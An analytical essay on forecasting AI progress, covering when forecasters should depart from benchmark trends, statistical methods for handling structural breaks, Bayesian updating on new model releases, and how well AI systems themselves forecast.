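The table sorts some examples by whether people predicted a break and whether one occurred. *AI 2027* doesn't fit in one cell, since the main break it predicts is still in the future.

| | Break occurred | No break occurred |
|---|---|---|
| **Break predicted** | Schmidt on AI mathematicians; Amodei on Anthropic's code, a year late | Hinton on radiologists; Musk on 2025; general slowdowns in 2022 and late 2024 |
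| **Break not predicted** | Minerva's jump on MATH; the faster pace from 2024 | WeirdML scores, which kept to a straight line |

The upper left cell is nearly empty if we count only forecasts with a date, a probability and a clear test. Neither Schmidt's forecast nor Amodei's qualifies. The lower right cell should be by far the largest, because most trends continue in most months, but people seldom announce that nothing unusual will happen, and nobody collects the announcements. The ordinary false-alarm rate is the share of quiet periods in which a forecaster predicted a break. It can't be calculated without the lower right cell, so we can't tell from the public record whether Schmidt foresaw the breakthrough in mathematics or simply often expects breakthroughs.

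## When should a forecaster depart from the trend, and by how much?

Forecasters can rarely check the track record of someone who predicts a break in the trend, so they have to judge the reasons that person gives. A good case for departing from the trend needs specific information that the data series lacks, a known mechanism by which it will affect the series, and some way to estimate how large the effect will be.

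Steinhardt's reasoning about MMLU in July 2022 had all three parts. He knew how Minerva and the record holder had done by subject, he could see that a developer might combine their strengths, and he could work out the size of the gain with simple arithmetic. In September 2024, people who had read about o1 had only the first two, because they could not tell how much faster progress would become. Someone in that position should give a wider range, extended mostly upwards, rather than replace one exact figure with another.

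Forecasters can sometimes use similar past events to estimate how far to depart from the trend. *Volatility Forecasting Using Similarity-based Parameter Correction and Aggregated Shock Information* (2024) mentions economists who adjusted their forecasts for the COVID-19 shock by the proportion by which the same model had missed during the Great Recession. The software described in *postshock* (2026) makes such corrections systematically, using a pool of similar past shocks. AI has few comparable events. In the year after Minerva's jump on MATH, the best score rose by 0.8 logit units. In the year after o3's jump on FrontierMath, it rose by 0.8 measured from OpenAI's own figure of 24% for o3, or 1.1 measured from Epoch AI's 18.7%. Two cases are weak evidence, but they give a forecaster a better starting point for the year after a jump than the slope of the jump.

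That a task seems hard is a weak reason to depart from the trend. A score of 2% already shows that the task is hard for today's models, so a forecaster who extends the trend and then lowers the forecast for difficulty counts the same evidence twice. The people who were too cautious about Cybench seem to have done this. Armstrong and Collopy list double counting among the usual biases of expert judgment. Difficulty is a better reason when the forecaster knows something specific about it, for example that many of the remaining problems contain errors, which would hold scores down however good the models became.

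The source of the information also matters. Armstrong and Collopy describe a product manager who sees a rise in sales as the start of sustained growth and an equal fall as a temporary slump. A company leader talking about the next model may have the same bias, even if they know more than anyone outside the company.

Before explaining a break in a trend, a forecaster should check that the test has stayed the same. Costa's *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) compared the time horizons of seven models on METR's old and new sets of tasks. Each doubling on the old set corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% range of 1.02 to 1.39. A steady doubling time of seven months on the old tasks would therefore look like 5.8 months on the new ones, even though the models had improved no faster. Costa also found that 52 of the 71 measurements in his audit came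 from METR's programme. Agreement among several METR results is weaker evidence of a break than agreement among several independent tests.

### Erdil's argument against extrapolating

Some forecasters think that extrapolating from the trend makes people too cautious. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks AI can already do tolerably well. But he argues that it fails for tasks AI can't yet do, because people who start from present abilities imagine only a better version of present systems. He expects most of AI's future economic value to come from tasks it can't yet do.

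His examples cover more than a decade. In 2013 the researchers Frey and Osborne wrote that what computers could do depended on a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency, and deep learning soon made that untrue. Later in the decade, economists described AI as a technology for making predictions cheaply, just before systems that generate text and images became dominant. The researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do did not mention programming, mathematics, answering questions or generating images.

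Erdil's most detailed criticism is of a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. The calculation starts from the finding that language models could affect about 20% of tasks, measured by wages. Automation would be worth its cost on 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. On these, AI would save 30% of labor costs, or about 15% of total costs, so the same spending would produce 1/0.85 times as much, a gain of 17.6%. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's figure. Erdil thinks this is reasonable for slightly better language models, but he objects to holding the 20% fixed for ten years. If AI came to affect 60% of tasks and nothing else changed, the estimate would triple to 2.4%.

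Erdil starts from the human brain rather than from present AI abilities, because the brain shows that a system with certain resources can do these tasks. He estimates that developers already have enough computing power to match a brain's running and its lifetime of learning, and enough data for most tasks. They lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one using at most 10^45 calculations, a limit he takes from thermodynamics. Developers have so far used between 10^26 and 10^30, and he expects that total to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which is three tenfold steps out of the 15 to 19 remaining. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall in any of those steps, the chance of finding such an algorithm by 2030 is 16–20%. He halves this to 10% in case the model is wrong, then argues that the true figure should be significantly higher, because developers can make up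 for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

The result depends heavily on a limit that nobody can measure. With a start of 10^30 and an upper end of 10^38, the same method gives 38%. The method also extrapolates a thousandfold growth in computing. Ray Kurzweil's 1999 forecast of human-level AI in 2029, which Erdil cites as a famous example of the approach, combined an estimate of the brain's computing power with Moore's law. Both forecasts use reasoning about the brain to set a threshold, then use a trend to estimate when computing will reach it.

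The main reply to Erdil is that experts using unaided judgment have made the same mistake. Frey and Osborne were reasoning about what computers are like, not fitting curves, and so were the experts in most of his other examples. These cases are therefore better evidence against anchoring on the present than against extrapolating trends. LEAP's experts were free to imagine new abilities, yet they predicted slower progress on FrontierMath than a straight-line extrapolation would have given, and Todd was far too cautious about the Millennium problems.

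Erdil's distinction between the two kinds of task is still useful, and it fits the evidence from scaling laws, which predict poorly while scores are near zero. He also suggested that AI might master scientific reasoning sooner than physical skills, because evolution has given people much less efficient algorithms for reasoning. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 fit that suggestion well, though he gave no date. When AI scores close to zero on a task, his argument is a good reason to forecast a wide range of dates, but it doesn't support a hunch that AI will take decades to master the task or will do so next year.

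### What protection against a break costs

Statisticians have several ways to reduce the forecast errors a break causes without knowing why it happened, but all of them make forecasts worse in some way when nothing has changed. To compare these drawbacks, suppose a forecaster has three years of quarterly scores on an index that rises 8 points a year, and that each score has noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about the same as the uncertainty in o1-mini's ECI score.

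A shorter data window removes results from before the break. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) gives the example of 500 observations whose average shifts halfway through. The average of all 500 is wrong by half the shift. Using just the last 250 removes that error, leaving only noise. If there was no shift, discarding half the data doubles the variance of the estimate. The increase is much larger for a trend, because the variance of a slope depends on how far apart in time the results are as well as on their number. Cutting 12 quarterly scores to six makes it about eight times as large.

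A less drastic option is to keep the old data but give them less weight. *High-dimensional forecasting with known knowns and known unknowns* (2024) explains that the weights should fade gradually with age if the process drifts a little all the time, but drop in a single step at the break if it broke once. The paper calls choosing the window or weights a difficult problem with no fully satisfactory solution, and suggests averaging forecasts made with several weighting schemes.

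Forecasters can also add the latest error to the next forecast. This corrects a forecast that is stuck at an outdated level, but it also carries the last result's noise forward. It works only if one miss tends to follow another in the same direction. In simulations for *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026), corrections based on past errors reduced the average squared error by about a quarter over the whole sample. After a break that made the series less persistent, the same corrections increased it by 11% or 21%, depending on the method.

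A forecaster who damps a trend assumes that growth will fade. If the trend is 2 points a quarter and each quarter's gain is 0.9 times the one before, the next four gains are 1.8, 1.62, 1.46 and 1.31. The forecast for the year is 6.2 points instead of 8, and the total gain can never exceed 18. Steinhardt did something similar when he projected that MATH scores would rise at 60% of their old pace, which made his forecast much better. Damping helps only when growth slows, so it would have made forecasts of the ECI after 2024 worse.

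Averaging several curves avoids relying on a single one. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) reports simulations with structural breaks in which a simple average beat three standard methods that set the weights from all past results. The simple average did better because the best forecaster before a break was often not the best afterwards. Weights based only on recent results could do better than the simple average, but they vary more by chance.

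The table applies four of these methods to the example index, leaving out the gradual down-weighting of old data. In the example, the forecaster's old line rises 8 points a year, and the table shows the results if the true pace is still 8 or has risen to 15.

| Method | If the pace is still 8 | If the pace is now 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the last six quarters | typical error in the yearly pace rises from 0.5 to 1.4 points | right on average, if the break came at least six quarters ago |
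| Add the latest error | typical error in the next score rises from 1.5 to 2.1 points | closes the gap so far, but next year's gain is still 7 points too low |
| Damp the trend by 10% a quarter | next year's gain is 1.8 points too low | 8.8 points too low |
| Average the old line with one rising 15 a year | 3.5 points too high | 3.5 points too low |

Only the shorter window fully adapts to the new slope, and that takes a year and a half of new data. A forecaster who can't wait that long has to estimate how likely the faster pace is.

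### Updating on new releases

Suppose the forecaster begins with odds of 1 to 9, or a 10% chance, that the index's pace has risen from 8 to 15 points a year. A company then releases a model whose score is six times as likely under the faster pace as under the slower one. Multiplying the odds by six gives 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. A second release with the same ratio raises the odds to 36 to 9, or 80%.

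The index would gain 4 points in six months at the old pace and 7.5 at the new one. The expected gain weights these by their probabilities:

- before either release, 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 7.5 = 4.35 points;
- after the first, 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 7.5 = 5.4 points;
- after the second, 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 7.5 = 6.8 points.

So the forecaster departs from the old trend in steps whose size depends on the evidence. With noise of 1.5 points, a gain of about 6.9 points over six months gives a ratio of six. A gain of 5.75 points is exactly halfway between the two paces, so it would favor neither, even though it is well above the old trend.

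The answer depends heavily on the starting odds. A forecaster who began at 1 to 99 would reach only 27% after both releases. The second release may also deserve less weight than the first. If both models came from the same new training method, a high score for one would make a high score for the other likely, regardless of the long-run pace. Using a ratio of two instead of six for the second release would lower the probability from 80% to 57%.

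The example also leaves out a one-time jump, which can look just like a faster pace at first. Suppose the forecaster starts with an 80% chance of no change, 10% for a jump and 10% for a faster pace, and the first release is six times as likely under either kind of break as under no change. The probabilities become 40%, 30% and 30%. The chance of some break has tripled to 60%, but a faster pace is still less likely than not, and the forecaster needs later releases to distinguish it from a jump.

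### Why the average is not enough

After the first release, the expected gain over a full year is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 15 = 10.8 points, which falls between the forecast's two peaks near 8 and 15. With noise of 1.5 points, the gain has a 7% chance of being within one point of 10.8, compared with 30% for 8 and 20% for 15.

A forecaster who reported only the average, with the usual margin for noise, would mislead anyone planning for fast progress. The chance of a gain above 14 points would appear to be 2% instead of the 30% in the two-peaked forecast. Reporting both peaks matters less for shorter forecasts because the peaks are closer together. Over six months they are only 3.5 points apart, and noise blurs them into a single peak skewed toward larger gains.

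The average is still a reasonable answer when a question allows only one number, as with Todd's midpoint forecasts in 2025. But a forecaster who expects to be asked for more than one number should record both paces and the probability of each, so that they can update the probabilities after the next release instead of making a new forecast.

METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before should be treated the same way. It comes with inside information, a mechanism (AI systems speeding up AI research) and a rough size. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that the comparison is with March 2024 to October 2025, when progress was already fast. If the ECI's 15 points a year represents that period, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times would mean roughly 20 to 45 points a year. However, METR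 says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. An outsider who moved the whole forecast to 30 points a year would be treating the middle of a very wide range as a measurement. It is safer to spread the forecast over that range and keep some probability on the old pace.

### Combining the trend with judgment

Forecasters who can't decide between a trend and a judgment can average them. Armstrong and Collopy recommend equal weights as the benchmark, especially for uncertain or unstable series. Averaging helps most when the forecasts make different mistakes. Armstrong and Collopy reanalysed a study of earnings forecasts for 96 companies and found that combining security analysts' forecasts with those of statistical models reduced the average percentage error by 5.2%, relative to the typical forecast being combined. Combining two statistical models reduced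 it by 2.1%, and combining two groups of analysts reduced it by 0.6%.

Averaging an expert forecast with the trend can make it more or less accurate. LEAP's experts expected an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, while the trend since 2024 pointed to 10.9 hours. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 6.1 hours, much closer than either forecast to the roughly seven hours that METR's latest results imply. For OSWorld in 2025, however, the survey median of 60% and the logit trend line's 54% were both below the actual 72.6%, so their average of 57% was less accurate than the survey alone.

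The weights should be set in advance. In one experiment that Armstrong and Collopy describe, people who made a forecast and then saw a statistical one gave their own too much weight, even after being told how inaccurate their first forecasts had been. American states that combined revenue forecasts by a formal procedure were more accurate than states that weighted them subjectively. Armstrong and Collopy advise recording any unequal weights and basing them on research rather than on the forecasters' opinions.

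A forecaster can also combine judgment and extrapolation by giving each a different job. *Enhancing Regime Shift Detection Using Unstructured Data* (2026), a study of the market for US government debt, has a language model read texts and judge only whether conditions have changed. A statistical test for structural breaks then checks its answer. Epoch AI's separate trend lines for reasoning models are similar, since a person decided which models were of a new kind and a fitted line measured their pace of progress. Both approaches use judgment to identify a change, which it does comparatively well, rather than to guess a growth rate.

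### Keeping a log of overrides

Forecasters can't tell whether departing from the trend helps unless they record the trend forecast they changed. A useful record includes the data series, the starting date, the curve, the forecast these produce, the changed forecast, the reason for the change and the date the question will be settled. Forecasters should also record when they kept the trend forecast, which public records of AI predictions omit.

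Cotra published what amounts to such an entry in January 2026, when she raised the trend's forecast for METR's time horizon from just under 20 hours to 24. If the horizon is now about a 40-hour working week, the trend was too low by about one doubling and her forecast by 0.74 of a doubling, so her override removed only about a quarter of the error. Anyone can work this out because she wrote down both figures and her reason, although METR's change of tasks makes the score approximate.

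A log of overrides has to be long before it is good evidence of skill. A forecaster whose overrides were no better than coin tosses would still have a 17% chance of beating the trend at least 7 times in 10, and a 6% chance of beating it at least 14 times in 20. Overrides that all concern the same advance in AI provide less evidence than their number suggests. Few AI forecasters have a long enough record. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of settled forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and recommend monitoring several indicators in real time with systems that can detect discontinuities. Sorting the log by the reason for each override would also help, since a forecaster may be good at spotting one-time jumps but bad at guessing how hard a task is.

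### Can AI systems do the forecasting?

AI systems could keep such logs on thousands of questions, and they now forecast general questions about as well as the best people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, though the institute last collected the human forecasts in 2024. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, and that AI systems may be copying market prices. In a newer comparison, reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten Metaculus professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain,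 compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

Researchers have also tested AI forecasters on trend breaks, with worse results. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave language models the early, exponential phase of 50 simulated epidemics, which later peaked and declined after a public-health intervention. Models that scored higher on the ECI gave worse forecasts, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between ability and accuracy. When growth was linear before a similar drop, the more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.61. The better models recognised exponential growth more readily and raised the top of their forecast range to follow it, so they were further off when the growth ended. The same pattern appeared in forecasts of house prices before the 2008 crash, hyperinflation, and 35 seasons of American measles. It did not show up on yes-or-no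 questions scored at a single threshold, the kind usually used to test AI forecasting.

Telling the models what the data described did not reliably improve their forecasts. When Merrill and colleagues said that a series showed COVID-19 cases in a named country, the more capable models became more accurate, but naming the countries in the hyperinflation data made no difference. Claude Opus 4.6's response on Brazilian prices in the 1980s mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise them, but its forecast still followed the trend, and the median was about seven million times too high. Most of the models had little chance to reason before answering, although in the strategy games that Merrill and colleagues also used, those that did reason showed the pattern more strongly.

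Those breaks were all reversals of fast growth, but the breaks that surprised people forecasting AI have mostly been accelerations. Early signs suggest that AI systems underestimate these accelerations too. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the best human and AI forecasters in early summer 2026 both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year.
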